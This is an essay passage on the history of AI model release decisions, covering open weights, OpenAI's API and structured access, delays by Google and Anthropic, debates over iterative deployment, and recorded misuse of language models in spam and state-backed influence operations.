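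Developers did not adopt a common procedure. In 2023 Solaiman still found no standards body for release decisions and no agreed interval between the stages of a release. Companies with similar businesses found it easier to agree. In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold hosted access to their models, issued joint advice on deploying them. VentureBeat, in *What development of LLM best practices from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs really means*, called the advice a possible first step towards industry standards. The Partnership on AI also shifted its attention from research papers to products. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) was open for public comment until January 2024, almost five years after OpenAI had asked for a discussion.

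### Open weights after GPT-3

OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 in 2020, and this time no student could copy the model in a few months, because it had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2 and cost millions of dollars to train. Leahy was one of the people who tried to copy it. According to Improve the News Foundation's short profile *Connor Leahy*, he is best known for co-founding EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. EleutherAI published GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights, in March 2021, a model with 6 billion weights that June, and one with 20 billion in February 2022.

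EleutherAI argued that safety researchers outside rich companies needed large models to study, and that withholding the weights protected nobody from those who could afford to train their own. Liang and colleagues cite Leahy for a related point, that a detailed enough paper may be as useful to a well-funded abuser as the model itself. They thought that papers in practice left out too much for this, but OpenGPT-2 shows that the gap between a paper and a working model can be small. It is odd that Leahy made EleutherAI's argument, because two years earlier he had decided not to release a poor copy of GPT-2 so that researchers would learn to respect one another's caution, and now he was trying to give everyone a copy of GPT-3.

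Hugging Face, which had kept the large GPT-2 private in 2019, also turned to publishing. It led BigScience, a project in which researchers from many institutions built a large multilingual model in order to publish it. In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, BigScience wrote that it wanted speakers of the model's languages to be able to examine it wherever they worked, and that it was also building ways to limit misuse.

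By May 2022, EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience broadly favoured open release, according to Liang and colleagues. OpenAI offered the public hosted access only, Microsoft offered hosted access to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. Meta announced OPT that month but limited the largest version, which was the same size as GPT-3, to researchers who applied. Soon afterwards Google published the weights of the Switch Transformers, the largest of which had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan*. BigScience released its model, BLOOM, in July. OpenAI's lead over open models had therefore lasted about two years with GPT-3, four times as long as with GPT-2, mainly because few groups could pay to train a model of that size.

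Meta tried restricted access again with LLaMA in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion weights, and even the version with 13 billion did better than GPT-3 on most tests. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that forbade commercial use. Within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked almost as quickly the year before. In July Meta dropped most of the restrictions and let nearly anyone, including most businesses, download Llama 2.

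### Publishing behind the frontier

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. OpenAI had not published o1's weights or training method, and it had hidden most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek worked out a training method anyway and published it as well as the weights.

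OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2. It approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the closed models it already offered. Two days after the release, it launched the stronger GPT-5. Meta, by contrast, delayed Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested that it might keep its most capable future models to itself because of new safety concerns. The guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) described both companies as converging on an unspoken rule that developers should keep their best models closed and publish weaker ones.

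AI21 Labs and the Grover team had followed much the same rule in 2019, publishing up to the level of what others had already released. The rule is a sensible way to limit marginal risk, but it doesn't cap how capable an open model can be, because a stronger one becomes acceptable every time the best closed model improves.

The commentary opposed the rule for a different reason. It called for restrictions only where there was strong evidence of harm, and noted that experts disagreed about how much AI helped attackers. If people had to rent the best models from a few companies, they could not inspect them, adapt them, or keep their own data private. Developers had already shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These are real benefits, and the evidence of danger was thin in 2025. The argument is harder to defend for hacking after 2026, when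 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The commentary also concedes, but discusses only briefly, that nobody can withdraw an open model once a danger comes to light.

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot tried a middle course with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Because it planned to publish the weights, it first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It published the weights on 4 November, and anyone with the skill and the data can now train the missing material back in. Still, no law required Moonshot to take this precaution, and most publishers of open weights have done less.

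### Why restraint bought little time

Training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper every year. Clark quoted a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and he roughly calculated that it would cost about $250 in 2024. He concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. An independent figure roughly supports his estimate for 2024. Willison (2024), in *28th May 2024*, described how the programmer Andrej Karpathy had retrained the smallest GPT-2 for $20. The full model is about 12.5 times larger, so training it on the same amount of text would cost about $250. Larger models usually need more text, so the true cost was probably somewhat higher, and Clark allowed for $500.

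Clark's figures imply that the cost of training fell by a factor of about 2.9 a year. If a model costs C to train today and the cost falls by a factor f each year, a group with a budget b can afford it after t = ln(C/b) / ln(f) years. At Clark's rate, a group with a tenth of the necessary money would wait about 2.2 years, and one with a hundredth about 4.3 years. Withholding can therefore keep a model from small groups for years, but only if no group that can already afford the training publishes an equivalent.

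When several rich groups can build a model, one of them will probably publish the weights even if most are cautious. Bostrom and others have called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the member with the most favorable view of it decides for everybody. Suppose five laboratories can each build a model, and each has a 20% chance of deciding to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten laboratories, it is about 89%.

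Real laboratories do not decide independently, and one laboratory's decision can make others more or less likely to withhold a model. The Grover team and AI21 Labs held back partly because OpenAI had. But once OpenGPT-2 and CTRL were public, the Grover team had less reason to hold back, and by November so did OpenAI. An agreement between laboratories would have helped to prevent this, but none of the proposals after 2019 were binding. Some developers also gain by publishing. Meta once described open models as a way to "control our own destiny", meaning that it would not have to depend on a competitor's technology.

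The delay was much shorter with o1 than with GPT-3. DeepSeek published a comparable model about four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

A few months is enough time to repair a good deal of vulnerable software, if somebody uses it for that, but it is much less than the "long, multi-year delays" that MIRI expected safety work on AGI to require. OpenAI's customers could use the o1 preview during those months. Rivals can collect answers from a model that is open to customers and train on them, so a developer that gives nobody access may gain somewhat more time.

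## The move from published weights to paid access

With each GPT-2 model, OpenAI had to choose between publishing the weights and keeping them private. In June 2020 it took a third option with GPT-3, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting approved customers use the model through an API. Brundage and colleagues had outlined such an arrangement in 2018 as "central access licensing", and by 2023 Google and Anthropic were offering chatbots on the same basis. Under this arrangement a developer decides who may use a model, for what and at what price, and can revise those terms later instead of making a single, final decision about release.

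### How GPT-3 became a product

The API began as a tool for OpenAI staff. One of several staff members whom Shevlane interviewed and identified by pseudonyms recalled that researchers set up a service in about January 2020 so that more colleagues could try the largest models, because new users kept discovering things about them. Staff soon thought the service might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, and the same interviewee said "we have a slight incentive to try and make some money".

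OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The first was that the income would pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights. The third was that OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing who had access, which it said made an API feel "inherently safer". The commercial and safety reasons are hard to separate, because the same control over access lets a company charge users and cut off those who misuse the model.

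GPT-3 suited paid access better than GPT-2 had. People often had to train GPT-2 further to make it do a particular job well, and they needed the weights to do that. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in the text a user typed. For instance, a user could ask for a translation into French, give "sea otter" with its French equivalent, and then type "cheese" for the model to translate. This property, which Shevlane calls pliability, let customers adapt the model to their own purposes without having a copy. From December 2021 they could also train GPT-3 on their own data, but the training took place on OpenAI's servers.

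Some OpenAI staff were worried about a race to AGI and tried to keep GPT-3 from attracting attention. One told Shevlane that they had delayed the paper for this reason, though "it's months, it doesn't really count". They also deliberately wrote a "really big, dull paper", and OpenAI published no blog post about it. But selling access to the model required publicity. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July 2020, nearly two months after the paper came out, as early customers posted demonstrations of the model writing software.

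Connor Leahy thought that the API restricted access to the wrong thing. He told Shevlane that publishing the paper had done "99.9%" of GPT-3's damage, because it showed everyone that making models larger worked. His percentage is rhetorical, but he was right to distinguish use of the model from what rival laboratories learned from it, since hosted access gave OpenAI close control only over use. Like the staged release of GPT-2, it addressed misuse but did not address the race between laboratories.

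### The application process and its end

OpenAI first offered the API in a free, two-month private test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). People had to request access, and they needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application built with GPT-3. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that type of use, how risky it was, who would use the application and how the developer would deal with misuse.

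Reviewers also asked how open-ended an application was. One that let anybody produce large amounts of text on any subject would have given its users nearly everything OpenAI's rules were meant to control. Developers could make approval more likely by limiting the length of the output, filtering it, restricting who could log in or having a person check the results. Staff sometimes obtained test accounts and tried to misuse an application.

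After approving customers, OpenAI relied mainly on software to monitor what they did. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Reading it all would have taken about 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. OpenAI built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to look for particular problems such as political propaganda. It also made the model harder to copy. Rivals can train a new model on an old one's answers, and this works better if they can see the probability the old model gave each possible next word. By default the API showed these probabilities for only the top five candidates, and customers had to apply for larger quotas.

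Hosting the model let researchers study it without receiving a file that somebody might leak, which removed one of the obstacles OpenAI had met with GPT-2. Choosing the researchers was still slow. By September 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and was starting with what it called a very limited number.

OpenAI then gradually dismantled the application process:

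- On 18 November 2021 it dropped the waiting list, citing better safeguards. OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live, and it banned content such as spam, malware, political campaigning and adult material.
- On 25 October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after they had submitted an application.
- On 9 November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register applications at all.

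The last two dates come from the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). In a later post, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI said that better automated monitoring had allowed it to remove the review. This may well be true, since two years of watching customers could have taught OpenAI which uses were harmless, and such learning was one of the purposes of the API. But the review also slowed down paying customers, and OpenAI's announcements give no figures for how much abuse the monitoring caught or missed, so outsiders had to take the explanation on trust.

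Three weeks after OpenAI ended registration, it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use to discuss almost any subject. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-3 had discouraged outside developers from building open-ended chatbots like this.

OpenAI has since brought back part of the review. Under an update, any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models needs prior approval from 20 November 2026. The update also details the restrictions on customers using the models' output to train competing models.

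### Structured access

While OpenAI was still vetting applications, Shevlane (2022) developed the company's practice into a general proposal in *Structured Access*. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that prevents the user from doing harm with the system, or from altering or copying it to escape the controls. Laboratories that print DNA to order work similarly, checking each order and keeping the printer in their own hands.

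A developer that wants to limit how people use its model also has to control copying and modification. Suppose it does not want people to use the model for medical diagnosis. It could remove medical writing from the training data, or turn away customers who plan to diagnose patients. Either measure does little if a customer has the weights, because the customer can retrain the model or pass it to somebody else. Use, copying and modification are all far easier to control when the model stays on the developer's servers.

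The proposal depends on a distinction between software as information and software as a tool. A file of weights is both, because people can read, copy and share it, and can also run it on a suitable computer to perform tasks. Discussions of publication norms had mostly been about which parts of the information a laboratory should reveal. Shevlane argued that for a technology with both good and bad uses, "there exists no sweet spot" at which people know enough for only the good uses.

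Shevlane illustrated this with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that was prone to offensive replies. The researchers published the model but left out the code that produces its text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could run the complete chatbot and get the same offensive replies. Shevlane saw a similar problem with GPT-2, whose smaller versions were less useful for writing fake news because they were worse at nearly everything. He therefore classed GPT-2's staged release as selective disclosure rather than structured access.

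The developer of a hosted model can allow one customer to summarise documents and forbid another to send spam. People often learn what a technology does to society only after it has become too widespread to withdraw, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. The developer of a hosted model can still correct mistakes, because it can see what customers are doing and change the rules. This is harder in practice, because businesses come to depend on what the developer has already allowed. When OpenAI's monitoring found sexual stories about children in the text game AI Dungeon, the company asked the game's makers to add a filter.

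Finer control also changed which risks OpenAI discussed. In 2019 it had worried mainly about fake text spreading online. Its rules for GPT-3 also covered sorting people's tweets by political opinion, extracting personal information and giving medical diagnoses, though GPT-2 could probably have done some of these things too. In his dissertation, Shevlane suggested that developers pay most attention to risks they can do something about. He allowed for other explanations, such as GPT-3's greater ability and the extra year OpenAI had to think. If he is right, a company with an API would probably say much more about spam than about a race between laboratories, which rules for customers cannot slow.

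The obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer, which also earns money from each customer it admits. Shevlane had two main answers. The first was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and he imagined a shared platform where experts would decide who could use models from many developers. The second was that publishing weights spreads power less than people suppose, because everyone is free to use the model without having any say in how others use it. Some technologies also mostly help people who are already powerful. Handcuffs are widely available but chiefly useful to the police, and employees cannot realistically use workplace surveillance software to monitor their bosses.

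These are good reasons to doubt that open weights would make society more equal, but they do not show that a company should hold the power instead. Shevlane's stronger answer depended on outside institutions that he proposed but that did not yet exist. OpenAI currently reserves the right to withhold access when it thinks this is necessary, and customers who disagree appeal to OpenAI itself.

### Google and Anthropic wait

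Other developers had capable chatbots in 2022 but did not give the public full access to them. Google announced LaMDA, a model designed for conversation, in 2021. The company stressed the model's versatility but warned that people might misuse it and that it could imitate hateful or misleading writing. Google released a limited public version in 2022 in an app called AI Test Kitchen, and it invited several authors to try a writing assistant based on LaMDA.

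In November 2022 a reporter asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, about the company's caution. He said it would not be responsible, at least at that stage, for Google to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

At a staff meeting that December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, also said the company had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried about answers that sounded right but were wrong. Years later, Pichai recalled that the internal version had been "a lot more toxic" and that Google had perhaps set a higher bar for an acceptable product, PPC Land reported. An analyst quoted by O'Brien pointed out that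 wrong answers are bad for a search engine, and Google earned most of its money from advertising beside search results. Google's caution thus served both the public and its own business, and it is unclear from its statements which mattered more.

Anthropic's reason for waiting was closer to what the safety community had advised before 2019. Its founders included people who had led the training of GPT-3. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public, mainly because it did not want to speed up AI development. Alexander and Bostrom had also worried about the pace of development, while OpenAI had held back GPT-2 over misuse. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the same reason for generally not publishing research on making models more capable.

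Anthropic nevertheless thought it had to build such models. It argued that some safety methods work only on large models and that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, so a laboratory that fell far behind would be studying the wrong thing. Anthropic built a model near the frontier but, for fear of speeding up AI, withheld it from the public for a time. A similar fear had earlier led MIRI to keep its theories private.

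By March 2023 Anthropic had begun offering Claude, explaining that the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. The Grover team had reasoned similarly in 2019. Both developers compared their models with what others had released, so another company's decision to release a model could lead them to stop withholding their own.

### What ChatGPT did to the firms that had waited

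OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about four weeks after Ghahramani's interview. It was free, and millions of people had tried it by early February. Google told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response, according to an internal memo that O'Brien mentions. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that ChatGPT set off a "code red" at Google. Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, in early 2023 and later renamed it Gemini.

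Google may have improved its model in those months, and it still talked publicly about testing for safety. But the timing suggests that it acted in response to a competitor, and there is no sign that it had solved the problems Ghahramani described. Once ChatGPT was available, the public could use a chatbot without LaMDA, so keeping LaMDA private only kept Google out of the market.

The safety community had feared this race but had described a different cause. Alexander and Bostrom thought that publishing code and ideas would bring competitors closer together. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's weights private and still set off a rush, because the product showed how many people wanted a chatbot. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called ChatGPT a "starting gun" for spending on AI and said it brought OpenAI capital and attention and helped turn it into a product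 company.

The table lists the main release decisions from GPT-3 onwards. For comparison it ends with gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI published in 2025.

| Model | Date | Weights | Who could use it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Private | Approved applicants, through an API | Income, the cost of running the model, control of misuse |
| GPT-3 | November 2021 | Private | Any developer in a supported country | Better safeguards |
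| LaMDA (Google) | 2021 to 2022 | Private | Google staff and invited testers, then users of a limited app | Misuse, wrong answers, reputation |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 | Private | At first, Anthropic's own researchers | Safety research, and not speeding up AI progress |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Private | The public, free of charge | Learning from users' feedback |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Private, with size and training method also secret | Paying subscribers, and developers from a waiting list | Competition and safety, for the secrecy |
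| o1 | September 2024 | Private, with most of the reasoning hidden | Paying subscribers and some developers | User experience, competition and monitoring, for hiding the reasoning |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Published | Anyone with suitable hardware | Less capable than OpenAI's closed models |

### Less publishing and many more users

The Charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less came true. The company eventually published all of GPT-2's weights, but only a description of GPT-3. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the make-up of the training data and the training method. Someone trying to copy GPT-4 had much less to start from than the students who rebuilt GPT-2.

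The Charter had also named "safety and security concerns" as the cause. The GPT-4 report gave two reasons for withholding details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. A year and a half later, OpenAI again listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. The forecast was therefore right about the outcome but at best partly right about the cause. Outsiders can't tell whether either safety or competition alone would have led OpenAI to keep these details secret. Brundage and colleagues had warned laboratories in 2018 not to cite misuse when their real motive was commercial, and OpenAI did at least name competition as well as safety.

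Fewer people discussing openness before 2019 had expected access to widen while publication shrank. Even Bostrom's list of the kinds of openness left out hosted access. VentureBeat reported that by March 2021, about nine months after the API opened and while OpenAI still had a waiting list, more than 300 applications used GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building with it.

Altman promised in December 2015 that everything OpenAI developed would be "available to everyone". He kept that promise in the sense that almost anyone could use ChatGPT, but broke it in the sense that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the model, run it privately or keep using it against the company's wishes. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open-sourcing, according to Fortune (2025).

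Drexler's idea of AI services came closest to what developers did, since GPT-3's customers bought something very similar. But many of those services ran on a single general model, whereas Drexler had emphasised many systems with different jobs.

### Models connected to the world

The expectation that developers would isolate a powerful system while they studied it proved much less accurate. In a 2015 blog post, written before he helped found OpenAI, Altman suggested that the law could require developers, past a certain point, to work only on computers with no network connection. He doubted that this would prevent anything except accidents, because "humans will always be the weak link", citing the AI-box experiments.

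In July 2021, a year after launching the API, he told a conference that some people wanted to build "a super powerful AI in a vacuum" and launch it only once they were sure it was safe. He did not think this would work. He said safe systems would come from releasing AI step by step while keeping the ability to pull it back.

Developers soon connected their models to the internet and sold the connection as a feature. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had already been using an early version of the model with web results for about five weeks. Nine days later, OpenAI introduced plugins, initially for a small group of users, which let ChatGPT look things up online, run code and use other companies' services. By 2025 OpenAI was also building agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with less supervision.

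One defense of the old expectation is that it concerned superintelligence, and GPT-4 was not superintelligent. OpenAI still treats confinement as an option for later. In its 2025 post on safety, it wrote that it might test dangerous future models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release something an AI had made instead of the AI itself.

The AI safety community expected developers to study a system before connecting it to the outside world. Instead, developers routinely connected weaker systems, and customers wanted each new model to browse the web, run programs and use their accounts. If AI improves gradually, no particular model is obviously the one to isolate, and isolating a model removes much of what customers are paying for. Yudkowsky warned in 2017 that there would be no clear signal of approaching AGI, and without one it is hard to tell which model to isolate.

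Some people proposed milder forms of isolation. *Staged release*, a post on an AI safety forum, suggested that companies first offer a frontier model without letting customers train it further or attach powerful scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks), and look for problems before adding these features. The author thought this mattered little while each model was only slightly better than the last, but much more once a small improvement could make catastrophic misuse possible.

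The same post noted that the term "staged release" had become vaguer since GPT-2. For hosted models, it could mean starting with a weaker version, fewer users or some features switched off.

### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

In 2025 OpenAI and Miles Brundage disagreed about whether the release of GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment. Nolan reported that Brundage called the staged release "100% consistent" with that policy and rejected OpenAI's claim that it had been cautious because it expected a sudden jump to AGI. The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account.

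OpenAI's own account from a year earlier, in a March 2024 comment to the US government, also agrees better with Brundage. OpenAI said it had been unsure whether GPT-2 would be useful for purposes such as writing phishing emails, so it had tried a staged release and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. It did not mention having expected a sudden jump, and it credited iterative deployment with benefits "across both product releases and weight releases". OpenAI was describing GPT-2 as an early experiment in learning from release, before using it in 2025 as an example of the opposite approach.

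Brundage still overstated how similar the GPT-2 and GPT-3 releases were. OpenAI could withhold the next GPT-2 model, but it could not recall one it had already published. With GPT-3, it could offer access to the strongest version immediately and tighten the rules later. One of the staff Shevlane interviewed described the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". That seems about right, because OpenAI already aimed to learn from use in 2019, at least from May onwards, but gained the means to reverse a decision only a year later.

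Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment for the models of the time but objected to the lesson OpenAI drew from 2019. Critics had demanded the full weights immediately, when nobody knew what effect they would have. The weights turned out to have no effect, he wrote, and the worries look silly only in hindsight. He also distinguished closed from open iterative deployment. A company can move faster when it hosts the model, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

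His main disagreement was about the future. He thought there had already been several jumps since GPT-2, including GPT-4 and o1, and that safety methods that had worked until then might fail at a later one, making experience with earlier models least reliable when it mattered most. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little between them, and that OpenAI's next systems might be very different from its last.

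*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which MIRI published in a series whose authors speak only for themselves, criticized OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". It pointed out that OpenAI expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to change it more than the centuries since 1500 had. Such progress could follow a smooth curve and still be too fast for anyone to learn much between one model and the next. Christiano had made a similar point in 2018, when he warned that even a slow takeoff might last only a few years. OpenAI's argument needs progress to be slow as well as smooth, and its post gives little reason to expect that.

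The MIRI reply did not discuss GPT-2, but it raised the same concern as Brundage about the burden of proof. If a company believes that its product could cause human extinction, the author argued, "it's on them to demonstrate that it will not cause everyone to die". OpenAI's answer is that some dangers show up only in use, and GPT-3's record partly supports this, since staff admitted to Shevlane that customers had surprised them. That is a good argument for releasing a model whose worst failures are tolerable, but not one that could do irreversible harm the first time somebody misuses it, because switching off the API afterwards would not undo the harm.

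Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment worked well only if a company also used it "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI had no such stopping point for GPT-2, but by March 2024 it had written one into its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI rated its own models and would not deploy one it rated a "High" or "Critical" risk unless safeguards brought the rating down to "Medium".

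## Misuse that was forecast and misuse that was recorded

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019, it warned of four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts, and spam and phishing. People have since used language models for all four. The resulting harm is harder to measure, because a developer can count the accounts it bans but rarely sees what happened to the people those accounts targeted.

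### What researchers measured in 2019

The best early evidence on misleading news came from two surveys by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, which Solaiman and colleagues published with their own findings. In the first, three sizes of GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article from its opening paragraph or two. Each model wrote 20 continuations, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the stories kept from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. The rate for the two larger models was about 75%, statistically similar to the rate for the real article.

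These were the best of 20 GPT-2 articles, chosen by a human reader. The second survey skipped that selection, which made it a better test of bulk spam. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest. If the rescaling was linear, 6.91 means an average of just under 3 out of 4 on each question.

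In the first survey, the 774-million-parameter model looked as good as the full one, and one of its stories was rated above the real article. In the second, the full model scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the full model's 200 readers, 19 gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the smaller model.

Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible, though one objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had already fought two nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but nobody said they thought a machine had written what they read. Credibility is only part of what a propagandist needs, however, because a reader can believe a story about a cargo ship without changing their opinion about anything.

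Researchers at the Middlebury Institute thought extremists might be less interested in using a model for fake news than in flooding the discussions under YouTube videos and Reddit posts, where almost any reply that fit the ideology would do. They collected manifestos, speeches and similar writing from four ideologies (white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. Each copy completed the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The researchers then fed the last sentence of its output back to it, repeated this three times, and joined the results. They made about 50 such texts per ideology.

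Software that groups texts by topic could separate the copies' output into the four ideologies fairly cleanly, so each copy had picked up the themes of its sources. But the copies sometimes strayed from their ideology. The white supremacist one attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out such arguments to rebut them. At that point the researchers had planned a survey of how readers would react to such texts but had not yet run it.

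The 95% accuracy of OpenAI's best detector depended on conditions that attackers could change. Anyone generating text can set how freely the model picks each next word. A detector trained on text from one setting could do no better than guessing on text from another, although training on one particular setting gave good results across the rest. Accuracy was also lower on short texts, passing 90% only at about 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to rely more on other clues, such as how long somebody took to write a message and how many accounts shared an internet address.

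OpenAI's monitoring of forums produced the only evidence about real attackers. Staff found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the code. The discussion had died down by mid-May. Several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but OpenAI could not see the results.

Because it was still difficult to get convincing messages out of a model without a person checking them, Solaiman and colleagues also predicted, correctly, that somebody would eventually build a public service for producing text in bulk. They compared it to the DeepFakes app, which had let people without technical skills make fake videos. They called such a service a substantial threat but could not say when it would arrive. OpenAI opened its own service seven months later, though users had to apply for access.

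### What OpenAI found on its own servers

OpenAI could see how customers were using GPT-3. In March 2022, almost two years after the model's release, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse it. The misuse often differed from what OpenAI had feared most. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and for malicious code from Codex, its programming model, but it also had to deal with spam advertising dubious medical products and with people role-playing racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had anticipated some but not expected it to be so common.

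OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. A pilot study of longer output found that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater risk. Eric Zelikman had made much the same argument about GPT-2 in The Gradient three years earlier.

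This was the first evidence from actual use, but it came from an unusual group of users. For most of the period, OpenAI vetted the people who used GPT-3, and someone planning a disinformation campaign had good reason to stay away or hide. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases, but said it was exploring ways to share statistics that year.

### Clark's verdict in 2024

In his 2024 retrospective, Jack Clark wrote that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He found that these uses were less imminent than OpenAI had thought and, so far, less significant. He thought the most disruptive use of language models was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade content to make money online.

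He concluded that people who understand a technology well may be right about what others will eventually do with it, but have a poor record of predicting when it will happen, on what scale, and how badly. A developer that is right about a danger but withholds a model five years too early gives up the benefits of release during those years without preventing any harm.

The evidence available in 2024 supported him on disinformation. In May of that year OpenAI described five influence operations from China, Iran, Israel and Russia that had used its models, mostly to generate social media posts and comments. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, researchers' 1-to-6 rating of how far an operation spreads. A score of 1 means the material never leaves a group of fake accounts on one platform.

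### Propaganda since 2024

Developers have published many more cases since then. The table gives their ratings for some of these cases, as reported in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

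| Reported | Operation | What it produced | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Russian network with a brand called Newstop Africa | Posts, later videos with an AI newsreader | 3 |
| August 2026 | Supposed expert institute in Israel, promoted from Russia | Posts, copied academic work, an index flattering to Russia | Low end of 3 |
| September 2026 | One person in Kenya | Political tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |
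| September 2026 | Iranian opposition network | Fake spokespeople, posts, impersonation | 2 |
| September 2026 | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake accounts, ghost-written testimony for the United Nations | 3 |
| October 2026 | Iranian network of invented journalists | Articles about the war between the US and Iran | 4 |
| October 2026 | Russian network in Latin America | Fake think tank, forged audio clips | 5 |

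The last two cases are the first that OpenAI has considered high-impact. According to Johnson, the Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. This is very close to what OpenAI feared in 2019. It also complicates the lesson OpenAI drew in 2022, because these were full-length articles rather than short posts. But the operators achieved little beyond publication, and the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media.

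The Russian operation, the most successful influence operation that OpenAI has reported, got much of its writing from people, and some of its best-known fakes were sound recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a forged recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial. In Ecuador it spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. Its think tank had real employees in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians and who seem to have produced most of its original content. The operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports about wages and staff.

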